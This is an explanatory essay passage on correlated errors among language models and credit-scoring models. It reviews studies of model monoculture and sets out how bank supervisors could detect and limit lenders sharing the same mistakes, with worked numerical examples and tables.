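In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to simulated markets in which language models bet on questions with one right and one wrong answer. Copies of a model can differ because it generates text partly at random, but the correlation between copies averaged 0.679. Ten copies were therefore worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679), or about 1.4 independent forecasters.

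| Models | ρ | Ten models are worth | Limit for any number of models (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Mistral | 0.833 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Copies of GLM-4 | 0.682 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Copies of Qwen2.5 | 0.614 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Copies of Llama | 0.588 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Average for copies | 0.679 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Models from different families | 0.396 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Here ρ is the correlation between right-or-wrong results, which was called r in the formula for joint refusals.

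Markets with 5 to 40 copies of Llama were right 66–70% of the time, no better than a single copy, at 70.2%. Much of the correlation came from preference optimisation, a late stage of training that steers a model towards preferred answers. In one pair of models that differed only in this stage, it raised the correlation (ρ) from 0.56 to 0.80.

The models were small, and many of the questions were based on popular misconceptions, which may have made their errors more alike. But Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result with nine larger models from seven families. They judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected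 if their errors were independent.

Choosing models from different families lowers the correlation but does not necessarily prevent joint mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used simple classifiers that classify claims as true or false using a language model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly.

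The second model's accuracy also matters. If two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Replacing one with a more distinct model would cut this to 8.2% if the replacement were equally accurate, but only to 9.5% if it accepted 25% of false claims.

Using models from different vendors also had no clear effect in the simulated freight market in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Agents built on three companies' models favoured the same carrier on the first day. That carrier's prices then rose, and some customers switched to others as a result. Lending may lack this correction, since well-connected borrowers on the Chinese platform described earlier paid lower interest rates.

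### When every model is wrong

The effective number of lenders is a poor guide to how many people every lender refuses, because it describes the average across lenders and an applicant needs only one approval. In the earlier example, the correlation between refusals was about 0.25, which makes the five lenders equivalent to 2.5 independent ones. If each lender refuses 10% of good applicants, the effective number implies that 0.1^2.5, or 0.3%, would be refused by all five, but the full calculation gave 0.6%.

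Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no formula based only on correlations between pairs can determine how often all members of a group err together. Suppose lenders A and B each wrongly refuse half of all good applicants, independently of each other. If lender C refuses only the good applicants on whom A and B agree, all three lenders refuse 25% of good applicants. If C refuses only those on whom A and B disagree, no good applicant is refused by all three. In both cases, C refuses half of good applicants and every pair of lenders has a correlation of zero.

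The problem also appears in real data. Chen gave mathematics questions to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of the 330 questions they had all attempted, or 5.2%. The correlation between the models' right-or-wrong results was 0.53, while the correlation between their underlying errors, estimated under a normal distribution, was 0.78. Using 0.78, a model with one shared factor, like the one used for the five lenders, predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of questions. Using 0.53, which is the wrong correlation for this model, it predicted only 0.16%.

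The table for five lenders may therefore understate how many good applicants are rejected by all five, though probably by less than a factor of 2.5, because the gap widened with the number of models. The gap might come from a few questions that every model gets wrong for reasons unrelated to its usual errors, such as a mistake in the answer key. In lending, a credit bureau file that records a default by someone else with the same name would have the same effect.

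The severity of shared errors depends on how they are measured. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 credit scores erred in the same pattern, a bank would gain nothing by averaging them instead of using the best one, but an applicant who could try 15 lenders, each using a different score, would almost always find one that judged correctly.

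### The case against alarm

Much of the worry about model monoculture concerns people whom every decision-maker rejects. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, argue that equal opportunity requires several routes to success, because the flaws of one test matter most when nobody can avoid it. Hedden and Raghavan think the critics overstate the danger. Focusing mainly on hiring, they examine three objections to monoculture, about exclusion, people's control over their prospects, and information.

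Hedden and Raghavan argue that sharing a model does not change how many people are excluded when the number of places is fixed. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking, though sharing may change which ten. They concede that this fails if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, because firms using varied models would then hire more people between them. They still extend the argument to lending, reasoning that creditors have a roughly fixed amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt.

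That extension is doubtful. When a lender with a profit threshold refuses someone, it can buy government bonds instead of lending to the next person in its ranking. Upstart's model, for example, tightened in 2025 even though funding from banks and credit unions was plentiful. A firm can also borrow from several banks at once, as the Italian firms did, so even a fixed supply of credit could go to fewer firms if every bank favoured the same ones. The hiring argument fits mortgages better, since a home usually secures only one main loan, and it may fit banks that are short of capital.

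The objection about control is that a single model gives people few ways to improve their chances, or gives everyone the same target to manipulate. Hedden and Raghavan reply that varied models favor people who are able to apply widely. The hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues supports this. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a match about seven times as likely when firms ranked people independently and at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. In lending, applying widely can also hurt borrowers, because credit files record the applications and a scorecard may count them against the borrower.

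Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about information the most persuasive. Suppose decision-makers keep choosing whichever of two options has done better so far. If they share all their data, a run of bad luck can make everyone abandon the better option, whereas separate groups are unlikely to have the same bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough time, separate groups identify the better option more often. This resembles the selective labels problem in lending. Hedden and Raghavan reply to the objection that real platforms experiment, and that firms competing for staff must try lower-ranked candidates anyway. The second reply again assumes that all the places will be filled, but lenders do not have to fill theirs.

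They also point out that a shared model can combine the evidence behind many separate ones. In their simulations, firms that shared the average of everyone's estimates made better hires than firms that each used their own. In the five-lender example, if the lenders have independent errors and each refuses 10% of good applicants, averaging their scores would cut the typical error by 55%. With unchanged thresholds, each lender would then refuse only 0.2% of good applicants, a large gain for the lenders. But all five would refuse the same 0.2%, so the share of good applicants refused everywhere would be 200 times the earlier 0.001%.

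A shared model that averages separate models' scores need not increase system-wide losses, because it reduces each lender's error to what the market's average error already was. This benefit depends on the separate models providing independent evidence, but ten language models from different families provided only about as much as two independent models would.

### When correlation differs between groups

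Correlation can change who gets credit even if the supply is fixed. In *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (2022, revised December 2025), Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski study colleges with limited places. They show that higher correlation generally gives more applicants their first choice, but when colleges' rankings of a group become more alike, members of that group are more likely to end up with no place.

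In a lending example, two groups of 100 people apply to two lenders, each with money for 50 loans. Half of each group prefers one lender and half prefers the other, and anyone who gets two offers takes the one they prefer. Each lender gives both groups the same distribution of scores, so neither lender discriminates on its own.

| Lenders' rankings | Group 1 without a loan | Group 2 without a loan | People with their first choice |
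|---|---|---|---|
| Independent for both groups | 50 | 50 | 59 |
| Identical for group 1, independent for group 2 | 62 | 38 | 76 |
| Identical for both groups | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In the middle row, each lender makes offers to 38% of each group. In group 1, the same 38 people get both offers, so the other 62 get none. In group 2, many people refused by one lender have a second chance with the other. More people get their first choice because the offers to group 1 overlap. All 38 people with offers in that group turn down one of them, so the lenders must lower their cutoffs to lend all their money.

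The benefits disappear if lenders use fixed thresholds. Suppose each lender still offers loans to 29% of each group, as in the first row, but now ranks group 1 exactly as its rival does. The number in group 1 without a loan rises from 50 to 71, and nobody in group 2 gains.

The group with the higher correlation could well be borrowers with short credit histories, for whom lenders may rely most on the same network signals. Castera and colleagues show that a group with higher correlation can lose out even if every lender treats it fairly by the usual tests.

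### How far this applies to credit models

None of these studies compares the scores that rival lenders gave to the same applicants. The German credit experiment used models with different tasks. The census experiment described earlier used tabular data, but its two firms were invented. A direct measurement would need several lenders' scores for the same people on the same date and data on later repayments, including those of people some of the lenders refused.

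The correlations of about 0.4 between language models can't show how much error credit models share. Language models learn from overlapping collections of public text, and preference optimisation then makes their answers more alike. A credit model usually learns from tabular data on a lender's own borrowers, and logistic regressions and boosted trees have no such later stage. Credit models could therefore share less error than language models, but they could also share more if the lenders buy the same bureau file and all lack the same fact about an applicant.

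A legal question has a correct answer, but a borrower with a 5% chance of default may default even if every lender judged the risk correctly. If every default counted as a mistake, even perfect models would appear to share errors. Bommasani and colleagues warn that their results for small tables of data may differ from those for large image and text models because the settings differ.

The language-model results would apply more directly if lenders used these models to read business plans or summarise accounts. The same misreading could then become an input to several lenders' credit scores, even if each lender had built its scoring model separately.

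## How supervisors could detect correlated credit models

Banking supervisors can get several lenders' scores for the same applicants, which outside researchers have lacked. They already inspect banks' models, and many have access to a register of who has borrowed from whom. With both, a supervisor could test whether lenders make the same mistakes, how much network signals contribute to them, and whether earlier lending decisions have made them worse. No supervisor appears to have published such a test.

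### Scoring the same applicants

The supervisor draws, say, 10,000 recent applications from a credit bureau, including some that every lender refused. It adds each applicant's network signals, such as the number of current lenders, before deleting names and addresses, because lenders can't look up an anonymous applicant's connections. Each lender runs the file through its current model and returns a probability of default and a decision for each applicant. The lender then retrains the model without the network signals and scores the file again.

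Dropping an input can make a model stricter or more lenient, so the supervisor adjusts each lender's threshold to keep its refusal rate the same. Dropping any useful input may also make models agree less, so the lenders repeat the exercise without an ordinary input, such as income. These results for three lenders are invented:

| | All inputs | Without income | Without network signals |
|---|---|---|---|
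| Correlation between two lenders' scores | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Applicants each lender refuses | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Applicants all three refuse | 1,000 | 800 | 500 |

If three lenders each refused 20% of the same 10,000 applicants independently, all three would refuse only 80 of them (20% × 20% × 20%). When their models use every input, all three refuse 1,000. Removing income lowers that to 800, and removing the network signals instead lowers it to 500, so the network signals account for more of the agreement. The lenders still agree on those 500 because they share other inputs and because some applicants are bad risks.

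A quicker method is to keep the existing models and set every applicant's degree to the average. This measures how much the current models rely on degree, but it creates unlikely applicants, such as a firm with twenty loans and two lenders. Retraining avoids that problem, but the retrained models may use another input, such as total debt, as a partial substitute for degree.

The test file also lacks information that only one lender holds, such as payments through its own accounts. That information makes lenders' scores differ, so the test may make the models look more alike than they are in daily use.

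### Why agreement proves nothing by itself

In the earlier model, a lender's score is the sum of true quality (q), shared error (c) and private error (e). If the three parts are unrelated, the covariance between two lenders' scores is

Cov(score A, score B) = Var(q) + Var(c)

Agreement between scores therefore measures truth (q) and shared error (c) together. Suppose the scores each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, as in the first column of the table. Private error then has a variance of 0.2, and the remaining 0.8 could be any mixture of q and c. If the 0.8 is all q, the error correlation ρ is 0. If it is half q and half c, ρ is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 0.67.

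Studying disagreements doesn't help either. Subtracting one lender's score from another's leaves e₁ − e₂, and the shared error cancels out.

Only repayment data can show whether lenders refuse the same applicants because network signals predict default or because the signals mislead all the lenders in the same way. Suppose three lenders reject anyone whose predicted default risk is above 10%, and all three refuse the same 600 applicants only when their models include the signals. If 20% of those applicants would default, the signals correctly identified them as a risky group. If only 4% would default, all three lenders have turned away profitable borrowers because of the same misleading input.

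A supervisor has to compare predictions with default rates in large groups, because a single default is little evidence of whether a model is accurate. Suppose three models predict average default probabilities of 11%, 12% and 13% for 2,000 borrowers who each have one lender, and 6% of them default. Chance would usually move that rate by only about one percentage point, so all three models overestimate the group's risk. A recession can raise defaults in every group, so comparing groups within the same year is safer.

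### Finding out who would have repaid

The selective labels problem affects supervisors as well as lenders, because nobody can observe whether an applicant who never got a loan would have repaid it. Supervisors can partly remedy this by following applicants whom one lender refused and another funded. Suppose lender A refuses 1,000 applicants, other lenders fund 960 of them, and 50 of those default. Even if the remaining 40 would all have defaulted, the default rate would be 9%. If the threshold for refusing a loan is a 10% default rate, A's refusals were too strict on average.

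In a second market, where lenders make similar mistakes, the others fund only 400 of the 1,000, and 20 default. The default rate for the whole group could then be anywhere from 2%, if the other 600 would all have repaid, to 62%, if none would have. The method is therefore least informative where herding is strongest. The funded applicants may also differ from the rest because the second lender knew something good about them, or they may have borrowed at a much higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

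Small randomised approvals can fill part of the gap. Suppose the lenders randomly pick 400 of the 1,000 applicants whom all three refuse in the table, and lend each 100. If the true PD is 4%, about 16 will default, and the supervisor can be fairly confident that the rate for the whole group is between 2% and 6%. With the earlier profit of 5 on a repaid loan and loss of 45 on a default, the lenders would earn 1,200 in total if the true PD is 4%, and lose 1,200, or 3% of the money lent, if it is 16%.

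A central bank could also score the applicants with its own model. Scaglioni (2026) uses random forests to estimate European firms' PDs from company accounts and credit-register data, then applies those PDs in a stress test of a network of banks and firms. Such a model's scores would be a useful comparison, but they are also estimates. If the model were trained on the same funded firms as the banks' models, it could make the same errors.

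Even complete repayment records can't reveal an error about a new kind of risk. Hurlin and Pérignon, in *The Safe-Tail Paradox*, find that the retail borrowers whom scoring models classify as safest are also the most exposed to losing income because of AI. Steady jobs and high incomes have historically gone with low default risk, but AI may threaten some of those jobs. Lenders could all rate these borrowers as safe, and years of repayment records could support that rating, until AI reduced the borrowers' incomes.

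### Testing for the feedback loop

To find out whether lending decisions have changed a network signal, a supervisor can compare models trained on values of the signal from before and after lenders began using it. Suppose lenders began using degree in January 2024. Each lender trains two models on the same 2025 loans and repayment records, using the same method. One model uses each borrower's degree on the day of the application, and the other uses the borrower's degree in January 2024, before degree influenced any decisions. Both models have to exclude borrowers who weren't in the network in January 2024.

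In a hypothetical result, the first model's probability of default is 9 percentage points higher for borrowers with one lender than for borrowers with four. In the frozen version, the gap is 5 points. Some of this 4-point reduction would occur without any feedback, because old information predicts less well than new. The supervisor can estimate that part by repeating the exercise for loans made in 2023, with the network frozen in January 2022. If freezing the network reduces the gap by only 1 point in that period, feedback could account for the other 3 points.

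Borrowers' circumstances may also have changed more in the later period, for instance because of a recession. If the register records the date of each loan, supervisors could make the test more precise by removing only the links that lenders using degree had created since January 2024.

Supervisors can use randomised approvals to test whether refusals themselves cause defaults, which freezing the network doesn't show. They would compare how applicants approved at random and those refused at random repay their existing debts. If the refused applicants fall behind more often, the refusals helped to produce the defaults that the models had predicted.

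### What the euro area's credit register can show

AnaCredit, the euro area's credit register, comes close to the common-applicant test for firms that already have loans. It covers bank lending to firms above a €25,000 threshold, and each bank reports its own estimate of each borrower's probability of default. A supervisor can therefore compare the estimates that different banks made for the same firm at the same time, each using its own data.

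In an October 2026 working paper for the European Central Bank (ECB) on AI and banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs), Buchetti and colleagues compared the PDs of different banks lending to the same firm. They had about 6.8 million observations from 2021 to 2024, each covering one firm, one bank and one quarter. Banks cut their PDs for firms in highly AI-exposed industries by about 5% on average, but the size of the cut varied between banks. Specialists, with at least 10% of their earlier corporate lending in the firm's industry, cut their PDs by 11–16% more than other banks lending to the same firm. Banks with long relationships with the firm did not differ from its other lenders.

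Banks can change their opinions together while their individual assessments still vary widely. It is unclear whether that variation reflected insight or error, because disagreement between specialists and other banks did not predict which side was right. It is also too early to validate the 5% average cut.

Buchetti and colleagues also found changes in the lending network. In highly exposed industries, a market leader's PD rose by about 8% relative to its smallest competitor's. Relative to the same competitor, the leader's chance of losing a given lender in a quarter rose by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 7.1%, and its chance of gaining a new one fell by 0.6 points, from a base of 2.2%. The leader's degree would therefore tend to fall, and a model that gives higher scores to firms with a higher degree would lower the leader's score again. These results are consistent with the first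 half of a feedback loop, but Buchetti and colleagues do not separate banks' decisions from firms' demand for loans.

One of their results suggests a simple test for shared error. Banks' reassessment of market leaders predicted some later credit trouble that the average of the banks' PDs had missed. A supervisor could look for the same pattern with degree by fitting

ln(odds of default) = α + β × ln(odds implied by the average PD) + δ × degree

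If δ is clearly above zero, firms with many lenders default more often than their lenders collectively expected. Private errors mostly cancel over thousands of firms, so a persistent gap points to an error the lenders share. Supervisors can run the test without access to the models. But it covers only firms that got loans, and a positive δ would not prove that the banks' models use degree.

Supervisors could use other warning signs instead of degree. *Earnings manipulation and probability of default* (Santoni, Allali and Dierick, 2026) compared banks' probabilities of default (PDs) in AnaCredit with a score that flags possible manipulation of a firm's accounts. The relationship was not linear and varied by country and industry, so a supervisor shouldn't assume that a high score always means the banks' PDs are too low.

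Registers become more useful when supervisors can link them to information about the banks' methods. Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025) studied relationship lending by combining the Italian register with a survey that asks banks how they assess borrowers. According to Gambacorta (2025), 9 of the 124 banks used big data and machine learning at the start of the sample, and 5 more began later. A supervisor could instead use the same combined data to test whether two machine-learning banks agree about a firm more often than two other banks do. With 14 such banks there are at most 91 pairs, and many of them share a bank, so the estimate would be rough.

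### What bank benchmarking measures

European supervisors already compare banks' credit models every year. Under EU law, banks that use their own models to calculate capital must report the results to the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank regulation across the EU. The EBA (2026) reported on data from 99 institutions at the end of 2024.

The exercise looks for models that differ too much. National supervisors must investigate banks that diverge significantly from their peers, and must act if a bank holds too little capital and its borrowers' risk doesn't explain why. By this measure there has been progress. Nearly all banks' average PDs for corporate loans fell within a range of 3.5 percentage points in 2015 and 2.5 in 2025, though the middle half of banks remained about as far apart as before. The EBA thinks regulators' work to make methods more uniform may explain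 the general decline.

A narrower range could mean that banks have removed private errors, which would raise ρ. Averages can't settle the matter, as an invented example of three banks lending to the same four firms shows:

| | True PD | Bank X | Bank Y | Bank Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms 1 and 2 | 2% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Firms 3 and 4 | 2% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Average | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Banks X and Y have the same average, but their errors are exact opposites. Bank Z's errors rise and fall with X's, so their correlation is 1, even though Z looks like the outlier.

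The EBA's comparison of estimated probabilities of default (PDs) with actual defaults is more useful for detecting shared errors, because it would show if most banks had underestimated the risk of the same class of loans. In every class, PDs were on average higher than the default rates of the previous ten years. This is reassuring if those years included enough with high defaults. But default rates on most retail loans have risen since 2022, and in some cases PDs have risen less. The EBA explains that PDs can lag because banks base them on long-run averages and are slow to update them. If banks follow the same method, their PDs could all lag at the same time.

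The comparisons also seldom help supervisors find new problems. When the EBA asked supervisors how they had used the data, in 49% of answers they said they had not used it to identify new underestimates, often because they were already dealing with the problem in other ways. Supervisors judged that about 10–13% of estimates in several loan classes were too low without good reason.

In April 2026 the EBA also published a staff paper, Thiele's *PD Model Backtesting in the Spotlight*, which uses regulatory data to test probability-of-default (PD) models against defaults. Thiele notes that most such evidence had previously stayed in banks' internal reports or confidential supervisory files. To detect correlated models, a supervisor would need to test each bank's model this way and then compare the errors across banks. This would still miss lenders that don't use their own models to calculate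 capital requirements, including many smaller banks.

### Why counting vendors is not enough

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial authorities, has proposed ways to monitor AI more broadly. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey with 28 responses, almost all from national authorities. These are some of its indicators:

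| Subject | Examples of indicators | What remains unknown about credit scores |
|---|---|---|
| AI adoption | Lists of AI uses by activity and importance; share of institutions using AI; AI patents and job adverts | Whether AI changes who gets a loan |
| Supplier concentration | Share of AI applications from outside suppliers; number of critical services that depend on one supplier; cost of switching | Whether lenders with the same supplier make the same errors |
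| Market correlation | Number of institutions using the same pre-trained model or training data; how far AI makes credit decisions without a person | Whether the shared component misjudges borrowers |

The FSB says that direct indicators of correlation, such as stress-test results or a measure of how AI models interact, "are not currently available". Only a few authorities ask institutions about herding or common models and data. Definitions also differ. For example, some banks report a model they bought and modified as a third-party model, while others report it as their own. Many surveys are voluntary, which may skew the answers, and no authority collects the data more than once a year. An annual survey could easily miss an episode like Upstart's in 2025, when a shared model tightened over a single summer.

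In November 2026 the ECB published research that again called for better data on AI use, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

Supervisors can learn little about credit from counting suppliers, as British figures cited by the FSB show. Outside suppliers provided 33% of AI uses in finance in 2024, up from 17% in 2022, and the three most common model providers made up 44% of those that firms named, up from 18%. But firms rated only about 16% of the uses from outside suppliers as highly material. If three banks bought the same chatbot to draft emails, they would add to the concentration figures, but their lending decisions would not become more alike.

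Even a count limited to credit models can mislead supervisors. Suppose three lenders buy software from one vendor, but each trains it on its own customers and inputs. Three others use different vendors, but train on the same bureau's file and use network degree as an input. The first group would look more concentrated by vendor, but Bommasani and colleagues' results on shared training data suggest that the second may well share more errors. A register of credit models would be more useful if it recorded the training data, the source of the repayment labels and any network signals, as well as the vendor.

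Supervisors can also use vendors' records of model updates to decide when to look for joint changes. The FSB cites work by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and price swings. In lending, a supervisor could compare approvals before and after an update, both at the lenders that use the model and at similar lenders that don't. If only the vendor's customers start refusing single-lender firms that week, the update is the likely cause. Supervisors would need at least another year of repayment data to establish whether those refusals are mistakes.

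## What supervisors could do about it

Supervisors who find that lenders share a mistake can restrict network signals, push lenders towards different models, get loans to some of the people whom every model rejects, or prepare banks for the losses. Each option has drawbacks, and lawmakers wrote most existing rules for other problems.

### Rules that deal with one lender at a time

In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey argued that wide use of deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind large neural networks, could make the financial system more fragile. They expected existing regulation, which dated from an earlier era of data analysis, to fall short.

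In guidance issued in 2011, American bank regulators told each bank to consider the combined risk of its models, including the chance that common data or assumptions would make several fail together. But a bank can do this only for its own models, because it has not seen other banks' models.

More recent international advice has the same limit. On 15 October 2026, the FSB published 12 voluntary practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), four concern governance of the whole organisation and eight the management of AI systems, such as data quality, testing and human oversight. None of the 12, as DIGIT lists them, involves comparing a lender's errors with those of its rivals. The practice on outside suppliers comes closest, since it covers concentration in the supply chain.

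The FSB's June consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), lists "market correlations" among four AI-related vulnerabilities that could threaten financial stability. It also warns that biased outcomes can reinforce themselves by generating the data behind later decisions. However, the FSB wrote the practices for individual institutions, and no lender can manage market correlations on its own.

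Voluntary practices can still change behaviour. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, predicts that the practices will influence supervisors and advises institutions to compare their own governance with them. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, urged the FSB to keep its approach based on principles and objected to turning the practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements (GFMA, 2026). In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's *AI in financial services* (2026) also takes the form of examples of good and poor practice.

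The EU's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, classes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. If such a system keeps learning in use, its maker must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will shape its later inputs. Of these rules, this one comes closest to addressing the feedback loop. But the duty applies to each system separately, and the high-risk class covers only scores for people, while much of the research on network signals is about companies. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

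| Instrument | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FSB's 12 practices | Voluntary | Each institution's own use of AI, including its suppliers |
| FCA's examples | Advice | Good and poor practice at firms |
| EU AI Act | EU law | Each system that scores individuals |
| Basel capital standards | Binding where countries put them into law | Losses on each bank's own loans |

None of these instruments requires anyone to measure whether different lenders misjudge the same borrowers.

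Regulators also tend to ask less of small institutions. The FSB draft allows smaller or less complex firms to apply only the relevant practices, in a modified form if appropriate. This makes sense for most risks, because a small lender's failure does little damage. But if 100 lenders each hold 0.5% of a market and all use one vendor's model, half the market's loans depend on that model, even though no single lender looks important enough for close attention.

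The same question applies to plans to modernise supervision. The FSB is consulting on high-level principles for this until 8 January 2027, separately from the AI practices. Starling Insights reports that before the consultation opened, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, proposed four principles of her own, including tailoring regulation to each institution's risk profile. According to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026), she also argued for lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI. Both ideas would work better against herding if "risk" included how many other lenders depend on the same model or data.

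### Limiting the signals that lenders create

A supervisor could restrict only the signals that lenders create by lending, such as degree, and leave payment and trade links alone. The gentlest version is to cap the number of lenders the model counts. In the earlier example of lender D, the model gives a borrower with one lender a PD of 10.9%, with two lenders 6.9% and with three 4.3%. With a cap of two, additional lenders would not lower a borrower's PD below 6.9%. But D would still refuse the borrower with one lender, because its PD is above D's 10% threshold.

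A delay deals with imitation more directly. If a new loan counts towards degree only after the borrower has made a year of payments, the next lender learns something about repayment as well as that a rival approved the loan. A delay also gives lenders time to judge for themselves before they start to follow the signal. In the urn example, there is a 40% chance that luck alone gives one of two identical borrowers more than 80% of the loans. That chance falls to about 11% if lenders assign the first ten new loans by coin toss and only then start to follow degree.

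The drawback is that new loans can be a warning. A firm that borrowed from five lenders last month may be in trouble, and a model with a one-year delay would not yet take those loans into account. Supervisors could avoid this by applying the delay only where a new loan would improve the borrower's score.

A third approach is to let lenders use degree freely if they can show that it improves predictions of repayment once the model includes the borrower's own record. Ordinary loan files aren't enough to test this, because they contain few of the applicants whom the model would refuse. A convincing test requires lending to some of those applicants, so this rule depends on the random approvals described below.

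No supervisor appears to have adopted any of these limits. The best objection to them is that network signals can carry real information, especially, as Muñoz Cancino found, about companies with little credit history. A strict limit could therefore shut out some of the borrowers it is meant to help. The signal would also be hard to define. A ban on degree would disrupt almost every lender if it covered the counts of open accounts and recent applications in ordinary scorecards. A one-sided delay therefore looks more promising than a ban, because it keeps most of the information and removes mainly the part that comes from lenders following one another.

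### Different models at different lenders

Supervisors could encourage lenders to use different data, inputs or types of model from one another. Lenders have little reason to do this on their own, because the benefit goes mostly to applicants and the financial system, while the lender bears any loss of accuracy.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants and the error correlation ρ is 0.5. They then switch to more varied but slightly less accurate models. Each now refuses 12% of good applicants, but ρ falls to 0.2.

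| | Similar models | Varied models |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants each lender refuses | 10% | 12% |
| Error correlation (ρ) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Good applicants refused by all five, per 100,000 | about 600 | about 80 |

Each lender wrongly refuses a fifth more applicants, but the number of good applicants refused by every lender falls by more than 85%. A supervisor concerned with access to credit might well accept that trade-off. The lenders might not, because less accurate models also approve more bad borrowers. If lenders earn 5 on a repaid loan and lose 45 on a default, as before, a rise in the default rate from 4% to 4.5% cuts profit per 100 lent from 3 to 2.75, or about 8%.

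The exchange is worth making only if the varied models use different evidence, because lenders can also lower ρ by making their models worse. The next table splits each lender's error into a shared part and a private part, as before, and compares two ways to lower ρ to 0.2.

| | Variance of shared error | Variance of private error | ρ | Typical error of one lender | Typical error of the average of five |
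|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Lenders add random noise | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.58 | 0.95 |
| Lenders use more independent evidence | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Noise adds private errors without changing the shared error. The correlation falls, but both the individual lenders and the market as a whole become less accurate. A cap on ρ would therefore treat the second and third rows as equally good, although one is harmful and the other is what the supervisor wants. The variance of the shared error would be a better target, but it is harder to measure because it requires good repayment data.

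Hedden and Raghavan point out that lenders could gain accuracy by pooling independent evidence, so forcing them to keep it separate would also sacrifice that gain. The case for deliberate diversity is strongest where lenders have little independent evidence to pool, and where an error would affect a whole class of borrowers.

Diversity among lenders' models can also be unfair. Two equally good applicants may get different answers because they happened to try different banks, and people with the time and knowledge to apply widely benefit most. The benefits may also not reach the borrowers who need them. If lenders build their own models for one group of borrowers and buy a shared one for another, as in the example from Gradwohl and colleagues, a policy that encouraged lenders to vary their own models would give second chances only to the first group.

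### Several models from one set of data

A credit bureau or vendor may hold the only large dataset on some borrowers. *Monoculture Robust Learning*, a theoretical paper of November 2026 by Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold, examines whether a developer in that position can train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person.

Ideally, each model would be trained on a separate dataset. If a model trained this way misjudges a particular applicant with probability q, then k such models all misjudge that applicant with probability qᵏ. With q at 10% and five lenders, this gives the 0.001% mentioned earlier, compared with 10% if the lenders share one model.

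Many learning methods make random choices during training, such as which records a random forest uses to build each tree. A number called the seed fixes these choices. With only one dataset, training again with a new seed may remove mistakes caused by an unlucky seed, but not those that come from the data. Logistic regression in its usual form has no seed, so a developer who runs it five times on one dataset gets the same model each time.

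The paper's guarantee applies to methods with what it calls pointwise replicability. This means that if the developer keeps the seed fixed and trains on two separate datasets from the same population, the two models agree about any given applicant with probability at least 1 − s. It may seem odd at first that this kind of consistency helps produce variety.

The proof resolves this with a grid for a single applicant. Each row is a seed, each column is a possible dataset, and each cell records whether the resulting model classifies the applicant correctly.

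1. Stability makes each row nearly uniform, so a seed is usually right whatever the dataset or usually wrong whatever the dataset.
2. If the overall chance of a mistake is q, at most a share 2q of the seeds can be usually wrong. Any more would push the average above q.
3. For most datasets, few seeds depart from their usual answer. The share that do is at most √s, except for a fraction √s of datasets.
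4. With a typical dataset, a new seed therefore gives a mistake with probability at most 2q + √s, and the developer draws a new seed for each model independently.

So if q is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √s over the choice of dataset,

P(all k models misjudge the applicant) ≤ (2q + √s)ᵏ

With q at 10%, s at 1% and five models, the bound is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. That is far above the 0.001% for separate datasets but far below the 10% for a single shared model. The bound holds for at least 90% of datasets, but on the rest all five models might fail the applicant together. Since a single shared model also fails this applicant 10% of the time, the bound does not guarantee any improvement on average over all datasets.

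Greater stability fixes this but requires far more data. If s is 0.01%, the bound falls to 0.04% and holds for at least 99% of datasets. The minimum amount of data required grows roughly with 1/s², and in this case it rises about 7,000-fold. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold conclude that splitting the data is usually better unless the developer wants stability for some other reason.

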